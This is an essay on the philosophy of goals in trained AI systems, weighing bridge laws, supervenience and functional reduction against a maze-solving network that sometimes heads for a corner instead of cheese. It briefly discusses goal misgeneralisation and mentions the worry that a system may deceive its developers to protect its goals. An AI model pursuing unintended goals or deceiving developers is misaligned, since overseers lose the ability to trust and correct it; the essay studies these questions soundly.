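# Bridge laws and the reality of goals in learned AI systems

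## What it means to say that a trained AI system has a goal

Engineers, journalists and safety researchers often describe AI systems as having goals. They might say that a chess program "wants" to control the centre of the board, or that a chatbot "is trying" to please its user. Such statements are goal attributions, in which a speaker ascribes a goal to a system to explain or predict what it does. Many arguments in AI safety rely on them. Anyone who warns that a system may deceive its developers to protect its goals assumes that it has goals, and anyone who says that a system has the wrong goal assumes that there is a fact about which goal it has.

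Philosophers disagree about what would make such statements true. An AI system is a physical device, and physicists can describe it without using the word "goal". Some philosophers therefore accept talk of goals only if a bridge law can tie it to a physical description of the system. A bridge law is a law or identity that links a term of a higher-level science, such as psychology, to a term of a lower-level one, such as neuroscience or physics. Other philosophers answer that biologists and economists explain a great deal in terms that match nothing in physics, and that a science of goals could do the same. The dispute is older than AI and comes from the philosophy of mind, where the same question arises about human beliefs and desires. Artificial networks are an unusually good test case because researchers can read and alter every number inside them.

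Here, "goal" has a modest meaning. On the philosopher Patrick Butlin's account, as reported in Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), a system is an agent if it can learn to select actions that help achieve a goal over several steps. To have desires, he holds, the system must also use its goals in practical reasoning and have acquired a coherent set of them through learning. Whether the system is conscious is a separate question, since it could have goals in the modest sense and feel nothing.

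### Networks, training and reward

A neural network is a large calculation arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer takes numbers from the units before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the output on. The weights stay fixed while the network is in use, but the numbers that flow through it, called activations, change with the input. Physically, weights and activations are patterns of charge and voltage in computer chips, and the arithmetic consists of transistors switching on and off. No part of the chip is itself a unit, and engineers can run the same network on a different make of chip.

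Training usually begins with random weights and a loss function, a formula that scores how badly the network does at some task. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the weights over many examples to lower the score. In reinforcement learning, the designers instead supply a reward, a number that a program records when the system does something they want, and the algorithm makes the actions that led to reward more probable. The result is a policy, a function that takes an observation and returns a probability for each available action. A learned system is any system whose behaviour comes from a process like this rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

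The reward or loss used to train a system does not by itself establish what goal the system has. The reward belongs to the training program, outside the network, and after training engineers can delete the code that computes it without changing how the system acts. The trained weights earned reward under the conditions of training, but many different sets of weights might have earned as much. Some critics make a corresponding mistake about language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers first train these models to predict the next word or word fragment in a text, and the critics conclude that predicting text is all the models do. Millière and Buckner call this the "redescription fallacy". It confuses the objective that shaped a system with a complete description of the system, and it ignores the later rounds of training, which optimise the model for other things. A trained system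 may pursue exactly what its designers rewarded, but someone has to study the system to show this.

### A network that looks for cheese

A small maze-solving network clearly shows the gap between reward and goal. Langosco and colleagues trained it, and *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) analyzes its internal workings. The network has 3.5 million adjustable parameters and fifteen convolutional layers, which apply the same small calculation at every position in an image. At each step it receives a 64-by-64-pixel picture of the maze and either moves in one of four directions or stays put. The maze contains a piece of cheese, and reaching it ended the episode and earned a reward of 10.

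Training ran for 200 million steps across 100,000 randomly generated mazes, and the cheese was always within a five-by-five-square region at the top right. In these mazes, going to the cheese and going to the top-right corner require nearly the same moves and earn nearly the same reward. Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen such networks, with regions from one to fifteen squares wide, and used the same reward rule for all of them. We therefore cannot tell from the rule alone which of the fifteen, if any, head for a corner.

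The difference showed when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 runs in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. The policy reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In others it carried on towards the corner, and in some it reached neither. A simple statistical model predicted the outcome 82.4% of the time from three measurements of distance, such as how far the cheese lay from the fork. Straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps needed to reach it, as though the policy were responding to how close the cheese looked in the image. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the context determines which. That is a reasonable reading, but the statistical model got more than a sixth of the outcomes wrong, and a sceptic could describe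 the same behaviour as one untidy habit of movement with no goal behind it.

In one of these runs, the policy reaches a fork with the cheese a few squares down the left-hand passage, and it turns left. There are at least four ways to describe this event.

The most detailed description is electrical. Charge moves through the chip and transistors switch, producing a final pattern of voltages. An engineer with a full description at this level could in principle work out every later state of the chip, including the one that moves the marker left on the screen.

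The numerical description leaves out the chip, so it fits any chip that performs the same arithmetic. The network takes in about 12,000 numbers (three colour values for each pixel), transforms them through its layers, and outputs five probabilities, of which "left" is the highest. About halfway through, it holds 32,768 activations, arranged as 128 grids of sixteen by sixteen.

An algorithmic description also includes what the numbers are for. Mini and colleagues found that in eleven of the 128 grids, which they call channels, activations are high at the place corresponding to the cheese's position. When they set one activation in one of these channels to a large positive value, the policy often headed for the matching part of the maze instead of the real cheese. Roughly speaking, the early layers locate the cheese and the later layers turn the location into a move. This account is incomplete,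 since moving the real cheese steers the policy better than editing the channels does. The researchers infer that there are other parts that track the cheese, which they haven't identified.

In the fourth description, the policy turned left because its goal was to reach the cheese. This explanation leaves out all of the machinery, but even a child could use it to guess what will happen if the cheese is on the right. All four descriptions are of the same event, and the first philosophical question is how the fourth relates to the other three.

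### Success, failure and whose standard

Part of the trouble is that attributing a goal to a system implies a standard for evaluating what it does. A system can reach a goal, miss it or pursue it badly. If the policy was going for the cheese, it succeeds if it gets there and fails if it ends up in the corner. "Succeeds", "fails" and "mistake" are evaluative predicates, which compare what happened with a standard. A list of voltages contains no such predicates, and the transistors switch according to the same laws whether the policy finds the cheese or walks past it. An engineer may say that a chip has malfunctioned, but that judgment compares the chip with its specification, which isn't part of the physics either.

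The goal we attribute to a system also determines which outcomes count as failures. Suppose the policy passes the turning to the cheese and goes to the top-right corner. It failed if its goal was the cheese, but if its goal was the corner, it succeeded and the people who trained it failed. Researchers call the second case goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal in conditions that differ from training. A network that moves at random has not misgeneralised a goal, and to tell the two apart an observer must already have some view of what the network was aiming at. The mazes in which the policy reached neither place are harder to classify, because it may have failed to reach the cheese or the corner, or succeeded at something nobody has thought of.

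Saying that a system failed can mean that its behaviour fell short of its own goal, whereas saying that its goal is bad judges the goal against what people want or ought to want. These two evaluations can differ. A policy that reaches the corner efficiently may do well by its own goal and be useless to anyone who wanted cheese. A program written to steal passwords may fail at its goal, and everyone except its author benefits from the failure. A theory of what goals are should explain the first kind of evaluation, because being open to success and failure seems to be part of having a goal at all. It need not explain the second, because whether a goal is bad depends on human interests and on ethics, and people who agree completely about what a network is pursuing can still disagree about whether the goal is bad.

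### How goals might depend on physical facts

Most parties to the dispute are physicalists of some kind. Physicalism is the thesis that everything is physical, and Daniel Stoljar, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism*, explains the usual way of making it precise with an image from the philosopher David Lewis. A dot-matrix picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, yet there is nothing to the picture except dots and gaps. Two pictures cannot differ in symmetry unless they differ somewhere in their dots. Philosophers say that the symmetry supervenes on the dots. In general, facts of one kind supervene on facts of another when there can be no difference of the first kind without a difference of the second. Physicalism then becomes the claim that any possible world which duplicates ours in every physical respect duplicates it in every respect, goals included. (Some philosophers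 add that the duplicate must contain nothing extra, to set aside worlds that match ours physically but also hold some idle non-physical stuff.)

Supervenience allows the relevant physical difference to lie outside the system. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind* cites examples by Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge that seem to show that what a person's thoughts are about depends partly on the person's surroundings. The same may hold for goals. If a network's goal depends on what training selected it to do, two networks with identical weights but different histories could have different goals. That would be consistent with physicalism, since the histories differ physically.

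The thesis that an AI system's goals supervene on the physical facts is much weaker than it sounds. Stoljar points out that even a telephone meets the standard for supervenience, because any physical duplicate of it matches it in every psychological respect, given that neither has any psychology. Someone who thinks that AI systems have no goals can therefore accept the thesis. It rules out goals that vary independently of the hardware and its history, but leaves nearly everything else about goals open.

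Realisation is a stronger relation. To have a higher-level property is to have some lower-level property that plays a certain causal role, and the realiser is whatever plays that role in a given system. If "aiming for the cheese" names the role of registering where the cheese is and producing moves towards it, then in the maze network the eleven channels, together with the parts that use them, would be at least part of the realiser. Quite different numbers might play the role in another network, which would make the goal multiply realised. The philosopher Andrew Melnyk defines physicalism itself using realisation, as the view that anything that can't be described in the vocabulary of physics is realised by something that can. Stoljar objects that the description of the role uses terms of its own, which a physicalist must also account for. This difficulty arises for goals because it is not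 obvious that one can describe the role without words like "success".

Physicalists disagree about what else is needed. Reductive physicalists hold that higher-level properties must be identical to physical properties, or that higher-level laws must be derivable from physical laws, with bridge laws connecting the two. Non-reductive physicalists hold that everything is made up of physical things, but that some higher-level properties correspond to no physical kind. Each run of the maze network can be a physical event even if there is no single physical property that all cheese-seeking systems share.

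Many physicalists do not ask for bridge laws. Stoljar says that physicalists need not accept reduction of that sort. Donald Davidson, whose 1970 essay "Mental Events" popularised the word "supervenience" in the philosophy of mind, denied that any laws connect the mental with the physical but still held that the mental depends on the physical. The non-reductive view is disputed. Melnyk (2008), in *Can Physicalism Be Non-Reductive?*, argues that attempts to spell it out through event identity, supervenience or realisation produce doctrines that are either reductive or not physicalist. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability*, Jaegwon Kim similarly argues that physicalists who accept multiple realisation must either deny that mental types make a causal difference or accept some form of reduction.

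Unlike reductive physicalists, who ask what a thing is made of, broad naturalists count a thing as natural and real if it figures in a good empirical explanation, whether or not physicists have a term for it.

### A dispute about which facts are natural

People who respect science can disagree about whether goals are natural facts. A narrow naturalist, who counts as natural only what natural laws mention, can grant that a finished science of the body would predict every movement a woman makes and every sound she utters, and still deny that her utility function appears anywhere in that science. (A utility function ranks outcomes, usually with numbers, to represent what an agent prefers.) On this view, the amount of cholesterol in her blood is a natural fact. Her preferences are also respectable facts, but natural science by itself does not supply them. The narrow naturalist then challenges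 others to say which basic physical facts entail that a living thing has survival as a goal.

The broad naturalist objects to the word "basic". Goals may well disappear at the scale of atoms, but so do rules and structures, and few people conclude that structures are unnatural. Facts about goals are natural if investigators can establish them by ordinary empirical means. Investigators can do this because a system that acts effectively to bring something about reveals its goal in its coarse-grained behaviour.

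The narrow naturalist can reasonably reply that behaviour shows what an agent wants only if we already know what the agent believes. A man filling a basket with apples may want apples, or he may want pears and mistake the apples for pears. The broad naturalist can propose looking inside his head, but the narrow naturalist will then ask what a preference would have to be for a brain scan to show it.

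The two sides are partly answering different questions, since the challenge was about what a goal is and the reply was about how people discover goals. One can soundly infer a fever from a flushed face, but a fever is not a flushed face. So the broad naturalist has shown that goals can be studied empirically but has not yet said what a goal is. The demand that basic physics entail facts about goals, however, is severe. It casts doubt on the reality of predators and prices as well as goals, so anyone who makes it should be ready to give up much of biology and economics or explain why goals deserve stricter treatment.

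The maze network repeats the apple-picker's case on a smaller scale. Throughout training, its behaviour fitted two goals about equally well. Moving the cheese separated the two goals, which favours the broad naturalist. But the resulting behaviour was mixed and still needs interpreting, which favours the critic. Researchers can look inside the network here, since every weight is recorded, but the weights are only numbers, and we would still have to explain what makes some of them a goal.

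### Four answers

There are four broad answers, which differ on what would have to be true for the maze network to have the goal of reaching the cheese.

According to the first answer, reduction, having this goal is identical with, or follows from, some physical or at least computational property. The research task is to find that property and describe it without using the word "goal" or related terms. If no such property exists, saying that the system has the goal is at best a loose way of speaking. This answer is attractive because it would let researchers settle disputed cases by inspecting the system.

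Defenders of autonomy think that demand is misplaced. They say the network has the goal if attributing it is part of a body of explanation that works in the way explanations in biology do, even if the systems that share the goal have no physical property in common. On this view, the goal is a real feature of the network, and an observer can be wrong about it. Its defenders need to explain what separates a working explanation from a convenient one, and they have to answer Kim's complaint.

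A third group holds that a system has a goal when an observer can make the best sense of what it does by treating it as having one. This view comes largely from Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". Millière and Buckner describe a strong, related view held by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who argue that our everyday practice of saying that chatbots answer questions already justifies ascribing beliefs and intentions to them, without examining the mechanism. For the maze network, an interpreter would point to the record of choices at the forks. The eleven channels would be interesting, but whether the attribution is true would not depend on them. Critics ask whether goals of this kind belong to the system or to the people watching it.

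The last answer, elimination, is that neither this network nor any other AI system has goals. In their survey, Millière and Buckner describe the default sceptical view as the claim that ascribing attitudes such as beliefs and desires to language models is a category error, which comes from the habit of treating machines as people. A milder version accepts such talk as a useful fiction. An eliminativist can accept every measurement that Mini and colleagues made, including the channels and the percentages, and reject only the word "goal" in their summary. The eliminativist then has to provide another description that doesn't mention goals but would have led someone to expect the policy to turn left when the cheese was on the left.

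## Bridge laws and what they would have to do for goals

A bridge law for goals would do for "goal" what the kinetic theory of gases did for "temperature", and philosophers who ask for one usually have that example in mind. Heat and motion were the subjects of separate sciences until nineteenth-century physicists learned to derive laws about heat from laws about motion. Ernest Nagel made this his main example of reduction in *The Structure of Science* (1961). By reduction he meant explaining the laws of one area of inquiry with a theory usually developed for another.

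### Temperature and the motion of molecules

Some reductions are straightforward. Newton's mechanics absorbed Galileo's laws of falling bodies, and both used roughly the same concepts. A problem arises when the laws to be explained contain a term that the explaining theory lacks. Mechanics, for example, has terms for mass, velocity and force but not for temperature.

Nagel works through the Boyle–Charles law for an ideal gas, pV = kT, where p is the pressure, V the volume, T the absolute temperature and k a constant for a given mass of gas. Suppose that the gas consists of a great many tiny, perfectly elastic molecules, which obey Newton's laws and exert forces only when they hit each other or the walls. Nobody can track them individually, so the physicist adds a statistical assumption. Roughly, and within limits set by the total energy, a molecule is as likely to be in one small region of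 the container, moving at one velocity, as in any other region at any other velocity. If the pressure is the average push that the molecules give the walls as they bounce off, it follows that pV = 2E/3, where E is their kinetic energy. (Nagel calls E the mean kinetic energy. For the equation to balance, it has to be the mean multiplied by the number of molecules.)

This closely resembles the gas law but lacks temperature. The physicist needs one more premise, 2E/3 = kT, to substitute kT for 2E/3 and get pV = kT.

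The extra premise is the bridge, and Nagel generalises from the example to two conditions on any such reduction. Connectability requires assumptions that link each term found only in the higher-level science to terms of the lower-level one. Derivability requires that the higher-level laws follow logically from the lower-level theory together with those assumptions. The link is needed because, with some trivial exceptions, a term can appear in the conclusion of a valid argument only if it appears in the premises. Someone who knew only the position and velocity of every molecule could not deduce any informative sentence containing the word "temperature".

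Nagel considers whether the link is true by meaning, by stipulation or as a matter of fact. He rules out meaning, because people who say that the milk is at 10 °C are not talking about molecules. The choice between stipulation and fact depends on how the physicist builds the theory. If temperature readings are the only measurements that connect the theory of molecules to experiment, nothing could test the link, and it works as a convention. But a physicist can also connect the theory to measurements of viscosity or heat flow, calculate the energy of the molecules from those, and check whether temperature is proportional to it. Redefining "temperature" as molecular energy would not help, because one would still have to show that the redefined word applied to the same states as the old one.

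A valid derivation is also easy to produce if people can choose their premises freely. Nagel thinks physicists would have been unimpressed if the kinetic theory had yielded only the Boyle–Charles law, with the help of a postulate added for that purpose. They accepted the theory because the same assumptions connected many laws that had seemed unrelated, improved on some of them and led to new ones. A bridge law for goals would have to meet this test too. If a researcher linked "has the goal of reaching cheese" to a pattern in one network, and derived from it only that this network goes to the cheese, the derivation would be valid but would explain very little.

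A successful reduction need not show that the thing reduced was unreal. Nagel gives the example of headaches, which Anderson quotes in *The Reduction of Theories*. If physiologists found out exactly which bodily conditions produce headaches, they would have explained headaches, but people would still have them. People who ask for a bridge law for goals therefore need not doubt that goals are real.

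Alignment theorists use the similar phrase "bridge hypothesis", as in the Alignment Forum post *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, for part of an artificial agent's own picture of the world. The phrase comes up in the problem of naturalised induction, which is how an agent should learn about a physical world that contains its own hardware. If a robot receives pixel values from a camera and is considering a physical theory about particles, the theory implies nothing about pixel values until the robot adds a rule connecting the two. The rule might be that a certain pixel reads "bright" whenever a certain part of the camera's circuit carries a high voltage. The logical gap is the same as the one between molecules and temperature. Filling this gap lets the robot test physical theories against its data, but does not settle what would make it true that the robot has goals.

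### Applying the model to a law about goals

The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who wanted to show that the demand for bridge laws was too strong, put the model into a general form. Take a law of some special science, meaning any science other than fundamental physics, which has the form "whatever is S₁ is, or goes on to be, S₂". The reductionist needs two bridge laws and a physical law:

- S₁x ↔ P₁x (something is S₁ if and only if it has the physical property P₁)
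- S₂x ↔ P₂x (something is S₂ if and only if it has the physical property P₂)
- P₁x → P₂x (whatever has P₁ has, or goes on to have, P₂)

These imply that S₁x → S₂x. If x is S₁, then it is P₁ by the first bridge law, P₂ by the physical law, and S₂ by the second bridge law.

This derivation uses only half of each double arrow, the step down from S₁ to P₁ and the step up from P₂ to S₂. The other halves matter because a term can occur on either side of a law. A science of goals would presumably contain laws about what systems do because of their goals, with "has goal g" on the left, and laws about which kinds of training produce which goals, with "has goal g" on the right. A one-way link from a physical state up to a goal would help with the laws about training but not with the laws about behaviour. Nagel makes the general point that only a two-way link lets us replace the higher-level term wherever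 it occurs. Even two-way links don't guarantee a good reduction, because the translated law may not follow from any physics we have, and simply adding it to physics as a new postulate would explain almost nothing.

Most everyday explanations that cite goals rely on something like the law that a system with goal g tends to do action a if it represents a as the way to achieve g. To derive this law, a reductionist would need a bridge law for each of three predicates, "has goal g", "represents a as the way to achieve g" and "does a", and would also have to deal with the word "tends".

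"Does a" looks easiest to bridge. In the maze network of Mini and colleagues, the policy goes left when the program selects the output for "left" and moves the marker. Even here the bridge law has to mention the game as well as the network, since the same five output numbers would move nothing if engineers connected them to a different program. The bridge law is much harder to state for a chatbot. Indefinitely many strings of words could count as reassuring a user, and they probably share no property that one could specify without already having the idea of reassurance.

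The bridge law for "represents a as the way to g" has to pick out a state that is about a particular action and where that action leads. The eleven cheese channels that Mini and colleagues found are a reasonable candidate for a representation of where the cheese is, but a poor one for a representation of turning left as the way to get there. The network may contain no representation of the second kind, because its later layers might turn a location into a move without representing the move as a means to anything. The bridge law must also cover mistaken representations, such as "left" represented as the way to the cheese when the cheese is on the right.

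"Has goal g" raises a difficulty that temperature did not. Temperature and energy are both quantities, so one equation connects every temperature with an energy. Goals such as cheese, a corner of the maze or a user's approval do not lie on a scale, so the reductionist needs either a separate bridge for every goal or a general rule for reading a system's goal off its physical state. Such a rule would amount to a theory of what makes an inner state aim at one thing rather than another, and philosophers have not agreed on one. Researchers also cannot look for this bridge on its own because, as with the apple-picker, we can explain the same behaviour by different goals if we also change what the system represents.

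The law about goals describes only what a system "tends" to do, and it has plenty of exceptions. The maze policy, for example, often missed the cheese. Some of these failures may be due to chance, because the network's outputs are probabilities, but the failures also varied with distance, so chance can't be the full explanation. If the physical law and both bridge laws hold without exception, any law derived from them does too. So either the bridge laws hold only for the most part, or the physical law is itself about probabilities, or what we can derive is a corrected version of the original law. Davidson denied that there are laws linking the mental with the physical for a different reason, based on the standards of rationality by which we interpret people.

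### How strong a link?

Philosophers have proposed various links, and "bridge law" can mean several of them. The table lists these links from strongest to weakest. "Physical property" can include facts about a system's history and surroundings.

| Link | What it would mean for the goal of reaching cheese |
|---|---|
| Definition | "Has the goal of reaching cheese" means the same as some expression in physical vocabulary. |
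| Identity | Having the goal is the same property as having physical property P, although the two expressions differ in meaning. |
| Lawful biconditional | It is a law of nature that a system has the goal if and only if it has P. |
| One-way sufficient condition | Any system with P has the goal, but a system may have the goal without P. |
| Bare supervenience | Two systems cannot differ in whether they have the goal unless they differ physically somewhere. |

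Each link implies the ones below it, except that sufficient conditions imply supervenience only if every case of the goal meets at least one of them. Supervenience implies that a sufficient condition exists, namely the complete physical state of the system and whatever else is relevant, but we can't tell from supervenience alone which parts of that state matter.

Hardly anyone still requires bridge laws to be definitions. In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, Kim quotes Geoffrey Hellman and Frank Thompson, who say the traditional physicalist wants explicit physical definitions of all scientific terms and call this unreasonably strong. Nagel had already given up the requirement because he thought no analysis of the word "temperature" would lead anyone to molecules.

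Type-identity theorists such as J. J. C. Smart and Herbert Feigl wanted identities between mental and neural states. On their view, being in pain just is being in a certain neural state, in the way that water is H₂O. A reductive physicalist of this sort would want such identities for goals too.

Many readers of Nagel take him to require only lawful biconditionals, which differ from identities. A dualist could believe that having a goal is an extra, non-physical property that a law of nature attaches to P, and still use that law in a good derivation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* points out that a biconditional can also be true by coincidence, so we cannot tell from its logical form what kind of link, if any, makes it true. In a 1970 paper, Nagel wrote that bridge laws state either identities of properties or lawful relations between the sets of things to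 which the terms apply.

Non-reductive physicalists usually accept one-way sufficient conditions, because they think a physical realiser is enough to give a system its goal. Francescotti (1998) treats the denial of identities between mental and physical properties as a defining claim of the position, but also records the common objection that the bridge principles needed for reduction do not have to be biconditionals. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes similar replies by philosophers who think reduction does not require identities. If they are right, some self-described non-reductive physicalists already accept most of what a reductionist needs.

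Physicalists must accept supervenience, but accepting it is not enough to make someone a physicalist. Kim (2005), in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, describes it as a commitment that all physicalists share, and observes that emergentists seem to share it too. Emergentists, such as C. D. Broad in the 1920s, held that complex matter gives rise to new properties that no one could have predicted from physics, but they could still agree that two physically identical systems must have the same emergent properties. Supervenience is also acceptable to broad naturalists, but they think a goal attribution can be true before anyone has found a stronger link.

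In *Philosophical Naturalism*, Papineau (1993) takes a position between these camps, arguing that physicalism requires reductionism about everything except the products of selection processes. If training counts as selection, even a strict physicalist like Papineau may not need to reduce the goals of a trained network. But it is unclear whether training counts, because the usual algorithm adjusts one set of weights step by step and does not choose among a population of rivals.

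### Why supervenience might not be enough

The best argument for asking for more than a list of correlations is that a list, however long, doesn't explain why any item is on it. Suppose researchers examined a thousand maze networks and found a certain pattern of weights in all those that went for the cheese and in none of the others. The correlation would be impressive, but they might have no idea why that pattern goes with that goal. Kim makes the corresponding point about consciousness, borrowing from William James, who wrote in 1890 that we can only "write down empirically" which thoughts accompany which workings of the brain. Without an explanation, we also have little reason to trust the correlation in a network of a new design, because we don't know what the correlation depends on.

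Supervenience does not fill this gap. Kim once called it a "surface" relation, in a passage that *The Myth of the Myth of Supervenience* quotes. When one set of properties supervenes on another, the two vary together, which suggests that some deeper dependence explains why.

The philosopher Terence Horgan turned this complaint into a demand that physicalists explain why supervenience holds. The idea of supervenience comes from ethics, where G. E. Moore was using it by 1922, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Moore thought that two things could not differ in goodness unless they also differed in their natural properties, yet he denied that goodness was a natural property. If these two views are consistent, showing that goals supervene on the physical does not show that they are physical, or even natural, which is why Horgan asked for an explanation. In *Troubles on Moral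 Twin Earth*, Horgan and Timmons (1992) extend the demand to every kind of supervenience. They use it against moral realists, who believe in objective moral facts, but they think physicalists can meet it for the mind.

Identities are attractive because they remove the need to explain why two properties always occur together. Nobody has to explain why the morning star is always in the same place as Venus, since they are the same planet. Likewise, if having the goal of reaching cheese is the same property as having a certain physical organisation, there is no correlation between them to explain. We can still ask for evidence that the identity is true, but we can't sensibly ask what law makes the organisation produce the goal.

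Some philosophers reject Horgan's demand. Zangwill (1997), in *Explaining Supervenience*, argues that some supervenience relations are brute, meaning that they have no further explanation, and *Physicalism and Moorean Supervenience* defends the view that supervenience of Moore's kind is compatible with physicalism. They are right that explanation has to stop somewhere. But the laws that physicists leave unexplained are few and general, whereas a brute law about goals would connect an enormously complicated arrangement of weights with an interest in cheese, and we would need further laws for corners and for pleasing users. It would be strange for explanation to end there. Horgan's argument does establish that a physicalist should want an explanation of how physical facts make goal attributions true, but not that the explanation must contain a bridge law of Nagel's kind.

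### Kim's functional reduction

Kim shares the reductionist's aim but rejects Nagel's method. In *Précis of Mind in a Physical World*, Kim (2002) argues that bridge laws are neither necessary nor sufficient for a proper reduction. They might not be sufficient because adding a bridge law to the premises uses the correlation without explaining it, which was the original complaint.

In Kim's alternative, one first defines the property by its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. Scientists then look for its realisers and explain how they play that role. *Functional Reduction with a Third Step* (Endicott 2023) quotes Kim's example of the gene. To be a gene is to be a mechanism that encodes and transmits genetic information. DNA turns out to do this (at least on Earth), and molecular biologists explain how. We need no separate law linking genes to DNA, because once we know what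 a gene has to do and that DNA does it, we can conclude that DNA molecules are genes.

To apply this to goals, we need a definition that does not use the word "goal". *Kim's Functionalism* gives a general pattern in which having mental property M means having some property φ such that input I causes one to have φ, and having φ causes one to produce output O. The descriptions of I and O must not mention M. For the maze network, we might say that a system has the goal of reaching cheese if it has some internal property φ such that an image with cheese at a given place causes φ to take a form specific to that place, and φ in that form causes the system to move along the path there.

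The definition contains no hidden reference to aims, because "path" and "along" are geometric terms. It also distinguishes cheese-seeking from corner-seeking. A network that always heads for the top-right corner doesn't meet the definition, because moving the cheese does not change where it goes.

The actual policy follows the path to the cheese at most forks but not all, so the definition has to specify how reliable a system must be. A threshold of nine-tenths would exclude this network and a threshold of one-half would include it, and nothing about the network gives us a reason to choose either figure. In Nagel's terms, this part of the link looks like a convention. A system that wants cheese but regularly mistakes something else for it would also fail to meet the definition, although we would ordinarily say that it has the goal and keeps missing it. To include such a system, we would have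 to identify which of its movements are failed attempts to reach cheese, and that is hard to do without bringing back the idea of success.

The law about goals raises a further problem for the definition, because in that law a goal produces behaviour only in combination with a representation of how to reach it. Functionalists handle such cases with a technique from David Lewis. They define several states together, as whatever set of properties stands in the relations that the theory describes, and call the resulting formula a Ramsey sentence. Here it would require two properties, φ and ψ, such that the image causes ψ, ψ and φ together cause moves towards the cheese, and ψ with some other property in place of φ would cause different moves. ψ would be the representation and φ the goal. In a person the two seem easily separable, since someone can know where the cheese is without wanting any.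 It is unclear whether they are separable in the maze network. The cheese channels could be ψ, but researchers have not identified anything they could replace to make the network use the same information to avoid the cheese. If there is no such thing, the network has the cheese-seeking role only in the simpler sense of the first definition.

Finding the realiser is an empirical task. Mini and colleagues did part of it with their experiments on the cheese channels, though the realiser must also include other parts of the network.

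Endicott concentrates on the final step, explaining how the realiser fills the role. He argues that without this step a reduction might leave a brute fact behind, as if someone identified DNA as the thing that transmits genetic information and then said that nothing explains why it does. In his view, scientists complete the step by explaining what the whole does through the behaviour of its parts. For example, they explain why water expands when it freezes by the way hydrogen bonds arrange its molecules. A similar explanation of the maze network would show how the early filters pick out the cheese from the coloured pixels, and how the later layers combine its position with that of the walls to make one move more probable than the others. Researchers have only an outline of this so far. Once they can explain the network's behaviour by its arithmetic, however, they will have less left to explain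 in physical terms than neuroscientists do, because engineers designed the chips to do that arithmetic and can say how the transistors do it.

Kim believes that functional reduction works for beliefs and desires, though not for the felt qualities of experience. Goals in the modest sense would also be reducible. His argument about mental causation is a separate reason for demanding reduction. But he reduces each instance of a property, and for the property itself he offers two options. We can say that there is no such property as having the goal, only a useful word that we apply to various physical properties, or we can identify it with a disjunction, the property of having this realiser or that one or another. Kim accepts that a disjunctive property would be unprojectible, meaning that what we learn from some instances would give us no reason to expect the same of others. Neither option would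 help much if a safety researcher studied one cheese-seeking network in order to predict the next.

Esfeld, Sachse and Soom (2011), in *Marrying the Merits of Nagelian Reduction and Functional Reduction*, make the related criticism that functional reduction as Lewis and Kim propose it does not reduce theories, and so cannot preserve the scientific quality of the higher-level theory. They propose combining it with Nagel's model. Endicott notes that functional reduction can identify the higher-level property either with the physical property that fills the role, as Kim does, or with the more abstract property of having some property that fills it. A philosopher who chose the more abstract property would have explained goals in terms of causes and effects without identifying them with anything physical, which would satisfy many non-reductive physicalists.

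### The defence of Nagel's model

By the end of the twentieth century, many philosophers considered Nagel's model outdated, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects their objections. Nagel treats a science as a set of explicit laws, which is a poor fit for biology and neuroscience, where researchers often work with models and mechanisms. Taken literally, Nagel's model makes every theory reduce to itself. It also seems to leave no room for correction, because if the new theory is true and the old laws follow from it, the old laws must be true too. In practice, a reducing theory often shows that the laws it explains were slightly wrong.

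In *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?*, Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010) argue that Nagel's analysis is nevertheless right. In their view, the alleged difficulties either disappear on closer inspection or turn out to be substantive philosophical questions that do not refute the model. Their version of the model also draws on Kenneth Schaffner's answer to the problem of correction, which is that scientists can derive a corrected version of the higher-level theory and then show that it is close enough to the original.

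That change helps with the word "tends". Nobody is going to derive the claim that the maze policy goes to the cheese, since it often doesn't. A more realistic target is the claim that the policy is more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese is closer to the fork, including by straight-line distance through the walls. This is roughly what Mini and colleagues measured, and one might derive it from an account of how the later layers use the cheese channels. Whether the corrected claim still attributes a goal depends on how close it has to be to the original. A sceptic could say that the correction has replaced the goal with a rule about distances.

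The defenders also argue that once scientists have reduced one theory to another, evidence that supports either theory supports both. Tešić discusses this argument in *Confirmation and the Generalized Nagel-Schaffner Model of Reduction*. Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues intend it for theories that cover largely the same ground. If it held for goals, observations of where a policy goes would support an account of its channels, and experiments on the channels would support claims about where it will go in untried mazes. This practical benefit is a better reason to want bridge laws than a general preference for physics, because it concerns what we could learn from them.

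Researchers might get some of that benefit without a strict derivation. *Against Rigour* (Franklin, 2026) looks at two debates about reduction in the philosophy of physics and argues that pursuing rigour has distracted philosophers from the questions that led them to the subject. No one has stated a single exact bridge law for the maze network, but researchers can already use a partial account to make some predictions, such as where the policy will often go when someone edits a cheese channel.

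A looser standard does not settle how general a bridge law has to be. Fodor objected that the physical side of a bridge law for a special science would be a long and miscellaneous list, because very different physical arrangements can do the same job. Defenders of Nagel can allow such lists, and for one network the list might have a single entry. A list covering all systems with the same goal would be useful only if its entries had enough in common that we could learn something about the others by studying one.

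## Whether the same goal has the same physical make-up in different networks

Some bridge laws match each term to a single lower-level term rather than a list of them. *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* (Millikan, 1999) gives the example of the cook's rule that baking soda bubbles when mixed with something sour. Chemists identify baking soda with sodium bicarbonate and sourness with the presence of hydrogen ions, and can then derive that the mixture gives off carbon dioxide. Goals might work like this, in which case all systems with the goal of reaching cheese would share some physical property that other systems lack. Many philosophers think that goals are multiply realised, so that two systems could share a goal and have nothing relevant in common physically. They used to argue about this with examples of octopuses and Martians, but researchers can now train a thousand networks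 on one task and compare them.

### Fodor on money

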